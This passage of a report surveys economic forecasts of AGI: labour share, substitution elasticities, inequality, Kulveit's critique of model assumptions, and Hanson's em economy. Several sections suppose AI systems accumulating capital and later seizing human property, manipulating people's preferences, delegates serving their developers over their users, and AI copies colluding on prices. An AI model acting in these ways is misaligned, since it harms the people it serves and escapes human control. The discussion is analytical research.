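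With compute doubling every year, this correction delays Cunningham's scenario by three to ten years. Nobody knows whether the number of operations a brain performs is a good guide to the compute its work requires. AI already does some office work with far less compute than the comparison would suggest, while physical work may require much more.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) explores that possibility. Moravec's paradox is the observation that mathematics is relatively easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as walking across a room or handling objects, are very hard for them. Bara assumes, for example, that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. If compute grows by 22 percent a year, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work only after 92. In between, the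 labour share stays at half. If machines can never do some essential physical work, the share remains at half permanently.

The 92-year figure depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, as Cunningham assumes, machines would take over physical work after 27 years. Even while people still do all the physical work, output in Bara's example would rise by about 10 percent a year with compute growing at 22 percent. Growth is this fast because he uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which no input is a strict bottleneck. With a lower elasticity of substitution, as in the moderate forecasts, physical labour would hold the economy back much more.

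Restrepo also considers AGI that does research. Ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances, and he measures how quickly with a parameter β. Output then grows at this rate:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If β is 2 and compute grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 30 percent. Restrepo concludes that AGI does not necessarily lead to ever-faster growth, because that would require compute to grow ever faster too. But he takes the growth of compute as given. If people invested a fixed share of output in new compute, growth in his model would accelerate without limit, because more compute would improve technology, better technology would raise output, and higher output would fund more compute.

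### Evidence on capital and labour

Much of this depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists have tried to measure for more than half a century. They typically study how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If this relative wage rises by 10 percent and firms use 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They found that researchers tend to publish large, statistically significant estimates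 and leave small or uncertain ones unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.5. When they also gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and use data on the return to capital, it fell to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

Knoblach and colleagues attribute the variation in estimates mainly to different assumptions about technological progress, but Gechert and colleagues found that these assumptions have little systematic effect. In their reviews, both teams reject an elasticity of 1, and therefore the Cobb-Douglas function.

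This greatly affects Cunningham's forecast. He counts AGI as labour, so a low elasticity makes ordinary capital the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most triple output without more factories and equipment. Under the saving assumptions used above, growth would eventually settle at about 15 percent a year instead of approaching 100 percent. The forecast would still be radical, since an economy growing by 15 percent a year doubles every five years.

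The estimates are less informative about whether AI can replace people, because they come from economies in which machines could not. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effect of AI on developing countries, notes that the estimates concern traditional capital. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, adds that economy-wide figures combine so many kinds of equipment that they reveal little about any one of them. An elasticity measured with lathes and delivery vans may well be correct for that equipment, but a forecaster who keeps using it will miss a structural break if robots can do everything a worker can.

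### Why full automation could make inequality grow

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use this break to revive an argument by the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to rise from one generation to the next, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that inequality will probably rise this way in the future.

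They compare capital to water in a desert. A few families who own all the oases can charge a lot for water, but if they all dig more wells, the price falls so far that they earn less in total and everyone else benefits. Similarly, when rich people built more factories, they competed for a limited number of workers, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Inequality may have risen for other reasons, but accumulation by itself tended to reduce it.

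Besides the estimates of the elasticity, Trammell and Patel point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient. The focus on labour therefore suggests that labour was the scarce input. They also argue that if machines had already been able to replace people, capital could have grown by itself and each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently. Rich economies have instead grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries.

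Full automation would end the correction. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" more loosely than usual, to mean a world where capital is abundant and machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute for it. People may still work in that world, but new machines are useful without them, so extra robots keep earning a return and capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent.

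Incomes would then be about as unequal as wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

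Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce robots or computers. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. Many of the most promising AI companies are also private, so only large investors can buy into them early. Differences in saving would widen the gap over time.

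This part of the argument depends on how people come to own capital. Trammell and Patel themselves note that redistribution could become easier, because governments would no longer need to leave people large rewards for working hard. The forecast assumes no such policies, and it would fail if governments gave everyone a substantial stake in capital in advance.

### Why poor countries could stop catching up

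For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labour. A country with many workers and few machines can import equipment and know-how, which quickly makes its workers more productive. Investors have a reason to build factories there because they can hire people whose labour other firms use poorly.

If robots can staff factories, abundant workers no longer attract investment. Suppose one country has ten times as much capital per person as another. If both earn the same return and reinvest the same share, both grow at the same rate, and the first remains ten times as rich. Trammell and Patel regard this as a first approximation. Countries with important natural resources could do better, as the Gulf states do when they attract data centres with cheap energy. But natural resources account for only about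 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

A poor country's GDP could also catch up with that of rich countries while its people's incomes did not. A poor country with sunshine and empty land might attract many robot factories, and its GDP would rise rapidly. If foreigners owned the factories, most of the income would go abroad.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Trammell therefore recommended that developing countries start buying shares in the world economy now, through state funds or by subsidising their citizens' investments. He would also keep training people to use AI, in case AGI takes a long time. Imas was less sure that these countries would fall behind. If freely available AI models stay only months behind the best ones, companies everywhere could use them, and the gains might spread as those from electricity did. This would help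 poor countries use technology as well as rich ones do, though it would not give them the capital rich countries already own.

### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may make machines much better substitutes for people and raise capital's share of income, but he disputes that the share must approach 100 percent. It could rise from 40 to 70 percent and stop there, leaving an economy where wages still matter and familiar policies still work.

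In Restrepo's model, machines can replace people in every task, yet people still earn the value of the compute their work saves, and their share of income falls only because compute keeps growing. The model shows that Albrecht is wrong to think labour would become worthless, however little capital there was, if machines became perfect substitutes for people. Such substitution is one of two ways he sees for the labour share to reach zero.

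The other way is for capital to grow without limit. People invest only if the return covers the loss in value of their machines and rewards them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward at 3 to 5 percent a year. For capital to grow forever, the return must stay above the sum of the two no matter how many machines already exist.

Capital accumulation can stop even when the elasticity is above 1. Suppose the elasticity in the formula from the beginning of this report is 2, and the capital stock starts at three years' output. The return on capital is then 13 percent. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return after that loss, people add capital until the return falls to 8 percent. By then they have nine times as much capital as at the start, output has risen 3.2-fold, total wages have risen by 80 percent, and the capital share has gone from 40 to 67 percent.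 This is the intermediate outcome that Albrecht accuses Trammell and Patel of skipping.

If machines were twice as productive, the return in this example would never fall below 10.7 percent, and capital would grow forever. Albrecht replies that rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. A chip may still work after three years, but nobody will pay much to use it when far better ones are on sale. He thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose a total of 30 percent of its value a year, which would raise the threshold to 33 percent.

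The threshold is high, but if progress continues, it probably does not preserve the intermediate outcome for long. In the example, machines would have to become about six times as productive to reach it. If new machines are 25 percent better each year, which makes existing ones lose value quickly, machines reach that level in a little over eight years. The threshold stays at 33 percent while the return keeps rising. In this example, the zero-labour outcome occurs at every level of productivity above the threshold, whereas Albrecht calls it a knife-edge, a result that occurs only under one exact set of conditions.

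His case is stronger if returns fall for other reasons, which could include scarce land or energy, or people losing interest in what robots make. Returns depend on what buyers will pay, so a machine that produces twice as much earns no more if the price of its product halves. Trammell granted on the podcast that this makes automation's effect on the overall capital share ambiguous. He still expects the share to rise, because in the past new automated products have kept people spending.

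Albrecht also objects to the progressive worldwide tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. If savers require a certain return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to provide that return. Workers then have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital to another country, but not from consuming their wealth instead of investing it. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more investment the tax would discourage.

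Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but think that limiting inequality justifies it. Much of the disagreement is about timing. While most people live on wages, a tax that reduces investment could leave them poorer even if the government gave them all the revenue. Once wages are a negligible part of their income, people have little to lose from lower wages and much to gain from a share of the capital.

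## The case that advanced AI breaks the models' assumptions

The forecasts of moderate and radical change differ mainly over how easily machines can replace people. In both, people still own the capital, buy the final products and live under governments that enforce contracts. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit (2026) argues that AGI could end each of these conditions, making most economic models of a world with AGI irrelevant or misleading. Kulveit, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), cites one example from each group of forecasts: Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains and Trammell's essay on capital.

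Kulveit's complaint is about how economists simplify the world before they do the mathematics. They reduce it to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. He thinks the mathematics is usually right, but that an economist with other intuitions could have found equally correct mathematics that led to a different conclusion. Critics can change an elasticity in the formula and see how the result changes, but they can't do this with an assumption that isn't in the formula.

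### AI systems as owners and consumers

In standard models, the final consumers are human. Firms' earnings go to owners and workers, who spend the money on what they want. Kulveit argues that if AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption too. An AI that bought telescopes because it wanted to map the sky would be a final consumer, like a person who buys a cinema ticket.

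AI customers would change forecasts of demand. Moll and Imas treat the need for buyers as one limit on explosive growth, and AI buyers would loosen that limit. But higher output would then no longer imply that people consume more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a term for this to the usual equation for capital:

change in capital = output − human consumption − resources taken by AI − wear and tear

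Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, people consume 75, and 10 units of capital wear out, so capital grows by 15. If AI systems take 20 units for purposes that benefit nobody, capital shrinks by 5 instead, although output is still 100 at first. The paper likens this to a predator feeding on the surplus, and warns that apparent prosperity could hide the decline. People can still become much richer if output grows faster than the amount the AI systems take.

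It is uncertain what AI systems would want to buy. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments with AI agents that had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Nobody told them to pursue economic goals, yet they produced things of value, exchanged resources and gave one another temporary support. Because the environment imposed scarcity, the experiments show how AI agents respond to need but reveal little about how they would spend abundant resources. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that today's training methods leave an agent's goals opaque. Language models sometimes make choices about risk and time much as textbook consumers do, but this may be because their training data includes economics textbooks.

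### Preferences and property

Economists usually take preferences as given and ask how people pursue them. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She also knows much less than adults and could easily be their victim, which is why the law limits how adults may influence children. Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection from AI. Economists could then no longer assume that people are the best judges of their own interests.

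This affects the forecast that people will spend more and more on services provided by humans, which is one of Moll and Imas's reasons for expecting moderate growth. Companies that sell automated services would want to persuade customers to buy those instead. If they succeed, automated goods could keep a larger share of spending and add more to growth. In the earlier example, automated goods contributed three times as much to growth when they kept 30 percent of spending as when their share fell to 10 percent.

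If AI changed people's preferences, it would also undermine the models that economists built in response to Lucas's critique, which assume that preferences stay fixed. But advertisers have long tried to change people's tastes without making demand unpredictable, so the argument requires AI to be much more persuasive than advertisers.

Most models also assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit observes that a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or company runs. It holds only while the state has the power, information and will to enforce it. Totalitarian and colonial governments took property on a large scale without AI.

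Investment depends heavily on this assumption. In the previous section's example with an elasticity of 2, savers needed a return of 8 percent and kept investing until they had nine times as much capital. If they also saw a 5 percent chance each year of losing everything, they would need a return of about 13 percent, and their capital would grow by only 9 percent in total. Forecasts of who becomes rich depend on the assumption even more, because the outcome depends on whose claims a future government will honour.

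### Firms, copies and the meaning of labour

The economist Ronald Coase theorized that firms exist because a manager can sometimes coordinate work more cheaply by giving orders than by negotiating a contract for each task. In his theory, a firm expands until the two methods cost the same. AI could make both methods much cheaper, so Kulveit thinks firms might change size in unpredictable ways, or the concept of a firm might become less coherent.

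Forecasts of slow adoption depend on firms being run roughly as they are now, because much of the delay comes from managers having to reorganise their companies. If software ran a company, its owners could copy the management and open another branch as fast as they could get premises and equipment. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect competition to push firms towards software management, because a firm that kept slower human decision-makers would lose customers to rivals that did not.

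Economists who model competition also need to count the competitors, which is hard if AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. Suppose ten equal firms sell a product for which a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 2 percent. In a standard model of competition among a few sellers, they charge about 5 percent more than the product costs to make. If all ten leave their decisions to copies of one AI system, and the copies act as a single seller, the price rises to twice the cost, although official statistics would still show ten firms.

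Pricing algorithms much simpler than advanced AI have already learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating, according to work by Calvano and colleagues cited in Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). Growiec and Prettner think copying AI systems could concentrate power much further, because the best system can run on all the available hardware and a small lead may grow until one system dominates. Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall assumes competition, so it would not cover such an economy.

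Kulveit's last example is the division between capital and labour. People produce, own and accumulate capital, whereas labour is what people do, and nobody can quickly increase the number of people. The division has failed before, since it is unclear whether slaves counted as labour or capital. AI systems may learn and invent like workers, but investors can have more of them built, like machines. Anyone forecasting a falling labour share therefore has to specify human labour, because statisticians could one day count AI's earnings as wages.

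### Ten assumptions at 60 percent

Kulveit uses a short calculation to show how such assumptions add up. Suppose an analysis depends on ten of them, each has a 60 percent chance of being right, and an error in any one would reverse the result. The chance that the analysis holds is then

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities this way is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably are not. If AI systems remain obedient tools, people will most likely remain the only consumers and also keep their property. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems remain obedient tools, and that each assumption then has a 95 percent chance of holding. If they do not, each has only a 25 percent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but all ten hold together 30 percent of the time, about 50 times as often as in Kulveit's calculation.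 Dependence can also make it less likely that all the assumptions hold. Kulveit accuses some economists of combining conflicting assumptions, as when they treat AI as a machine that anyone can replicate but also expect it to be too busy to do people's jobs.

Few forecasts depend on all ten assumptions. For example, a forecast of total output may not depend on who owns the output. If only three of the ten matter, the chance that all three hold is 22 percent if they are independent and 44 percent in the example where they share a common cause.

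The figure of 60 percent is only an illustration. If each assumption instead had a 95 percent chance of holding, all ten would hold together 60 percent of the time, even if they were independent. The calculation is a good reason to ask economists to list their assumptions, but it is weak evidence of how likely any particular forecast is to fail. In a comment under the essay, Kulveit estimates the chance that the central assumptions hold in his two examples at roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell.

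Kulveit allows that a model of one part of the economy can be useful if its author marks clearly where it stops applying. He objects when people repeat a paper's conclusion in summaries and on social media without the conditions it depends on.

### Two rules that conflict

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more specific argument about capital and labour. He defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. Such a bundle is both a worker and a manufactured product. Economists have a long-run rule for each, and Byrnes thinks the two rules cannot both hold for AGI if its market is to reach equilibrium.

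The rule for workers is that a larger population does not lower wages in the long run, because new people create more work by adding demand and starting businesses. For products, the rule is that higher demand does not raise prices in the long run, because manufacturers build more factories and learn to produce more cheaply.

Suppose an AGI does work worth $100,000 a year and costs $50,000 a year to provide, so companies want more of them. As the number of AGIs grows, the value of each one's work stays at $100,000 by the rule for workers, while the cost of providing one falls by the rule for products, say by 20 percent with each doubling. After ten doublings, an AGI costs about $5,400 a year, so adding another is more profitable than before, and companies would not want to stop at any number.

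Byrnes concludes that this market has no equilibrium and would expand explosively. He points to humanity as a precedent, since a few thousand early humans became eight billion people with an $80 trillion economy. A factory that could build a copy of itself from common materials and sunlight might multiply faster than people do. Cyanobacteria are natural factories of this kind and can double in a day.

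One economist's answer to Byrnes is that a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while the quantities keep growing. This is correct, and growth models often describe such paths. If machines can do all the work in the Solow model, it produces much the same loop that Byrnes describes. His argument counts against the common expectation that the price of AGI will settle and the rest of the economy will stay recognisable, but it does not refute growth theory.

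The rule for workers also requires other inputs to grow. Suppose AGIs do all the work, the supply of buildings and equipment is fixed, and the production function is Cobb-Douglas with a labour share of 0.6. Each doubling of the workforce then reduces the value of an extra worker by 24 percent, but the cost by only 20 percent. After about 13 doublings, an extra worker is worth no more than it costs, and the expansion stops.

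Byrnes expects producers to design around most shortages. He infers that intelligence needs no rare materials, because brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. There is also plenty of open land for solar panels. He seems right about particular materials, but less clearly right about the time needed to build mines, factories and power lines. Even in the example with fixed equipment, the workforce would reach 7,000 times its original size before growth stopped.

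### Who ends up with the capital

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same kind of criticism of Trammell and Patel in *Dos Capital*, published the week their essay appeared. He accepts that growing inequality follows from their premises, but says their argument also needs several premises they leave unstated. The world must keep supporting human life, and people must remain the main owners of capital and be able to invest sensibly even though AI thinks far better than they do. Governments must also respect private property without limit, even when one person owns a galaxy, yet remain strong enough to collect the capital tax that Trammell and Patel recommend.

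Mowshowitz's main objection is that AI systems that could own property would end up controlling nearly all of it, because the best returns would go to AI systems that someone had directed to seek them. If the law did not let them own anything, they would find it hard to operate and make transactions. He also thinks that AI systems with property might agree to take what people own while respecting one another's claims, as powerful groups have often done to rich but powerless ones.

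As a reader commented under Kulveit's essay, good returns alone would not make AI systems the owners of the money they invest. They could hand the proceeds to people, as fund managers do for their clients. But Kulveit had already described a case in which people lose out even though nothing goes wrong. A wealthy donor sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI in charge because human trustees would be less reliable. The AI does what the donor asked, but the foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests the income, so no person ever receives the money.

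Mowshowitz also doubts the remedies. He argues that inheritance taxes would raise little if medicine had ended ageing, and that a consumption tax would fall on people but not on AI systems, which do not consume in the usual sense. He cares less than Trammell and Patel about inequality itself. Someone with a secure income of $10 million a year is not poorer because another person owns a galaxy, although great wealth can buy power. He worries more that people whose work has no economic or military value would have no bargaining power. Whatever they received would be charity, though a very small tax would be enough to make everyone comfortable.

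Mowshowitz's criticism of Albrecht is less convincing. He asks why anyone would study how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has. But Albrecht was writing about the return on capital, which determines whether people keep building machines long enough to reach that world.

### Forecasts that survive the criticism

Another reader asked Kulveit for a model whose conclusions fail once AI systems consume goods or influence what people want. The forecasts of explosive growth and a falling labour share seemed to this reader to hold in both cases. This is the best reply to Kulveit, and it is largely right. In Restrepo's model, output grows with compute because computers can do all the essential work, whoever owns them. In the last economy in the previous section's table, people contributed 1 percent of output, and that share would be the same if AI systems owned the other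 99 percent. Growth might even be faster if those AI systems consumed little and reinvested the rest.

The forecast of explosive growth is less reliable if property rights fail. Someone has to pay for the extra compute, and investment can fall sharply when savers fear losing everything.

Forecasts of people's incomes hold up much less well than forecasts of output. Restrepo's guarantee for total wages relies on a zone without AGI, which workers could set up only if someone let them keep the land. Trammell and Patel infer future inequality from how wealth is divided among Americans today, but we could infer little about living standards from that division if AI systems came to own most wealth. Kulveit's verdict that the models are irrelevant or misleading is therefore too harsh on forecasts of output, though much fairer to forecasts of who will benefit.

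### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, also rejects the division between capital and labour, and has proposed a replacement. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, begin with the observation that producing anything takes a physical action and instructions for carrying it out:

output = F(hardware, software)

Hardware includes human muscle, machines and computers. Software includes human thought and digital programs such as AI. Inputs within each group can replace one another, but hardware and software are gross complements. A mechanical digger can replace a man with a shovel, but neither is useful until someone or something decides where to dig. If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, the formula becomes the standard one with capital and labour. The old models are therefore a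 special case that worked well while only people could think.

The framework also separates the automation of physical work from the automation of thought, which economists often treat as one event. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have replaced muscle, and workers have moved to jobs that require thought. Growiec and colleagues argue that this shift shows only what happens when machines take over physical work. They call it false comfort, though many people take it as evidence that new jobs always appear. They add that machines have already replaced people in physical work, as they replaced horses.

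They applied the framework to US data from 1968 to 2019 by splitting labour into physical and cognitive parts. Digital programs made up a rising share of software over the period, and software as a whole grew faster than hardware. Improvements in workers' skills and knowledge contributed most to economic growth, followed by digital software. These findings support the framework as a description of the past, but they cannot test its forecast for AGI because people did the essential thinking throughout the period.

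The forecast depends on AI being easy to copy. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, its owners can run it on every available computer at almost no extra cost, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. Economic growth then rises towards the growth rate of computing power, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 percent a year. They assume that energy and other equipment keep up, which is a strong assumption when inputs are complements. If computing power grew by 25 percent a year but power stations and mines grew by only 3 percent, and production needed both, economic growth would eventually fall back to about 3 percent.

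Growiec himself does not expect this growth to help people. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a summary for readers of the forum LessWrong, he explains that he turned to studying existential risk because future growth will most likely no longer benefit humanity. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, bring ownership into the framework and compare five scenarios:

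| Scenario | What limits growth in the end | Who receives the income in the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Human thought | Workers and owners of physical capital |
| AI takes over some essential tasks completely | Human thought in the remaining tasks | Workers and owners of physical capital |
| AI can do all essential tasks | Computers, robots and other physical capital | Owners of physical capital |
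| AI systems also keep their own earnings | Physical capital | Mostly AI systems |
| AI systems stop respecting human property | Physical capital | Whomever the AI systems choose |

The share of income going to owners of AI software may soar at first, but in the long run it tends towards zero in every scenario where people own the AI. The reason is the same as in the house example, where design became so abundant that it made up almost none of the cost. Software is like the design because anyone can copy it onto another computer, and the computers are like the construction.

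The fourth scenario comes closest to Kulveit's concern. AI systems manage their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside people, whose property they respect. Growth speeds up, but the gains go to the AI systems. The framework requires no new mathematics for this, because it treats capital owned by AI exactly like capital owned by foreigners, since in both cases the income doesn't go to people in the country.

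Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital, and their capital grows by 15 percent a year while people's grows by 3 percent. The AI systems would own half of all capital after 42 years and almost 99 percent after 80. People would by then have more than ten times as much capital as at the start, so they would not be poor. But Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka warn that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and the AI systems might then stop respecting human property.

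The illustration depends on people's capital growing more slowly. If people could buy shares in the companies that AI systems run, and reinvested as much of their income, their share of capital would not shrink. The three economists deliberately leave saving behaviour and market structure open, so their framework does not determine whether these conditions would hold.

### Rebuilding the standard of success

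Economists also use models to judge whether an outcome is good. The first welfare theorem, a central result in economics, states that under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) asks whose gains and losses count when some AI systems act on their own.

He lets an AI system have one of four statuses. A tool has no welfare and does not count, nor does a delegate, which chooses on behalf of a person. An agent counts because it makes its own economic decisions, and a welfare subject counts because it may be sentient. Somebody has to assign the statuses before trade begins, and whether an allocation is efficient may depend on how they are assigned.

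Perrier proves that the theorem still holds if markets or institutions deal with several new problems, such as delegates whose aims differ from those of the people they serve. For example, a shopping assistant that favours sellers who pay its developer a commission imposes a cost on its user, and the user's budget must include that cost. If all AI systems are tools and people's rights stay the same, the result reduces to the familiar theorem. The proof is useful mainly as a list of the conditions that would have to be met. It assumes that someone has already dealt with manipulation and conflicting aims, which were among Kulveit's reasons for doubting the models.

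Ruan instead changes the goal, defining value as the difference something makes to the lasting ability of people and communities to flourish, within social and ecological limits and with attention to who gains. Prices, profits and GDP remain signals of value, but only partial ones, because a medicine designed by AI might do immense good and cost almost nothing, while a monopolist might charge a high price for something harmful. Some losses, such as the destruction of a community's basic health or autonomy, cannot be made up by convenience elsewhere.

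The theory has no equations, and Ruan presents it as a way to evaluate outcomes in many scenarios, not to predict which one will occur. Forecasters cannot use it to estimate how fast an economy will grow, but it could change what they try to predict. Two people who weighted health and freedom differently would still rank the same future differently, and Ruan asks them to disclose those weights. The theory currently counts only benefits to people and the planet, but Ruan would extend it if there were credible evidence that AI systems are sentient.

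## The case that scarcity, competition and selection outlast any technology

Kulveit's objections concern particular arrangements, such as human consumers, firms and enforceable property. Some economists think a smaller set of principles would survive even if all those arrangements disappeared, and that these principles would be enough to make a forecast once someone has described the future world in detail.

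Since the 1990s, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied the future by picking a technology, assuming that it works and applying ordinary economic theory. He proposes this method in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, where he complains that writers who get the physics of the future right often combine it with laughable economics. He says economists who look more than a few years ahead make the opposite mistake, ignoring specific technologies and assuming the economy will keep working much as it does today.

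### What the core contains

| Principle | Meaning | What it predicts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Resources cannot serve every purpose at once | Someone or something has to choose |
| Opportunity cost | Using a resource means giving up its best other use | When one use becomes more valuable, every other use costs more |
| Budget constraint | Nobody can spend more than they have or can borrow | Buyers on average buy less of what becomes dearer |
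| Competition | Rivals want the same customers or resources | High profits attract imitators until little profit is left |
| Selection | Whatever grows fastest becomes a larger share of the whole | Future owners resemble today's fastest growers |

Scarcity, competition and selection do not require human beings. Suppose a shopper divides $100 between bread and milk at random, with every split equally likely. On average, $50 goes on bread, which buys 50 loaves at $1 each but only 25 at $2. Demand falls when the price rises, even though the shopper has no preferences. Demand from an AI system whose goals nobody understood would fall in the same way, but a forecaster would still not know which goods it wanted.

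Even together, the five principles do not determine growth rates or wages. Competition pushes prices towards costs, but costs depend on technology. Selection favours whatever multiplies fastest, but forecasters still have to work out what that is.

In *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, podcast host David Wright asked Hanson whether social science has any immutable laws. Hanson disliked the word "immutable" because forever is a long time, but he named competition as one of the most robust guides to strange worlds. It has lasted for billions of years, mostly among organisms that knew nothing of their rivals. He said competitors will probably also keep what they acquired later: memory, rules for making choices, the ability to plan around other agents' plans, language, and institutions such as law that help agents coordinate. He also said that the Industrial Revolution would have been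 hard to anticipate a thousand years ago, and that future minds could differ greatly from human ones.

### Slow growth and fast growth

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a small model to ask what explosive growth would require. People save only if the return makes up for waiting. He puts the annual return they need at 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per person, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. He derives the 3 percent from evolution. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for a child one generation later about half as much as resources today. Discounting at 3 percent a year halves a value in 23 years, roughly one generation.

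The other half of the model is arithmetic. Total growth equals the return multiplied by the share of capital that people use to make more capital. Call that share s, and adjust it for benefits of investment that go to people other than the investor. With the world's population growing by 1.4 percent a year, as it was then, consumption per person grows at this percentage rate:

growth = (3s − 1.4)/(1 − s)

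| s | Growth per person |
|---|---|
| 68% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 95% | 29% |

In the slow mode, at the top of the table, better technology mainly leads people to save more, and the return stays close to the minimum they need to be willing to wait. In the fast mode, people already save nearly all they can, so better technology raises the return and growth speeds up. Hanson estimated that s was only 13 percent in 1750. If it kept rising at the same pace, it would approach 100 percent around 2150.

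He doubted that a single invention could bring the date forward. It would have to raise the return on the worst project still worth starting, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Improving a few good projects does little, because rivals race to start them early and use up the extra profit. The formula also requires the population to grow by less than 3 percent a year, or consumption per person shrinks. Humans reproduce slowly enough to meet that condition, but minds that a factory could copy would multiply too fast.

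In a companion paper, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of roughly steady growth:

| Period | Output doubles every | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

He thought the world was still moving towards the last doubling time; the actual figure at the time was about 15 years. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

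Two speed-ups are a very small sample. Hanson also checked what his curves would have predicted from data up to 1900. One version implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he preferred implied only 22-fold. The timing of a speed-up was harder to predict than the growth rate. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson cited a median projection from this historical work that growth would jump around 2025, with output then doubling every one or two years. No such jump had happened by late 2026. The pattern also lacks a mechanism, which Hanson's later work on copied minds tries to supply.

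### Why cheap copies of minds would earn so little

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls this model an em, short for emulation. An em thinks and behaves like the person scanned, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it with all its skills in moments.

If the hardware and power for an em accountant cost $1 an hour and its work is worth $50, whoever makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so copies multiply and the pay for accounting falls. An em that refuses to be copied for less than $10 doesn't stop this, because another good accountant will accept $9. Pay stops falling only when it is near $1. Hanson expects almost all wages to come within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once roughly a thousand scanned people compete for jobs. He compares this to the world before industry, when population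 grew until most people had barely enough to live on. Ems would be poor in this sense without being hungry or ill, and could spend what little leisure they had in beautiful virtual surroundings.

Human workers would have to compete at the same rates. Restrepo's guarantee for total wages would not protect them if anything besides labour and compute were scarce. In Hanson's 1998 model of machine intelligence, doubling every input less than doubles output, as would happen if land were fixed. Wages in the model fall as fast as computer prices, which he assumed would halve every two years. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* relies on the same kind of diminishing returns. In all of these models, competition ties pay to the cost of a copy but does not determine how much that pay will buy.

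In Hanson's model, with what he considered conservative numbers, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines can replace workers and by 45 percent afterwards. *The Age of Em* describes much faster growth, with output doubling every few weeks. An economy that doubled monthly would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Factories in the book's world can produce workers as fast as they produce machines, so growth doesn't have to wait for children to grow up. Hanson bases the doubling time on how long today's factories take to produce their own weight in goods, and on past speed-ups in economic growth.

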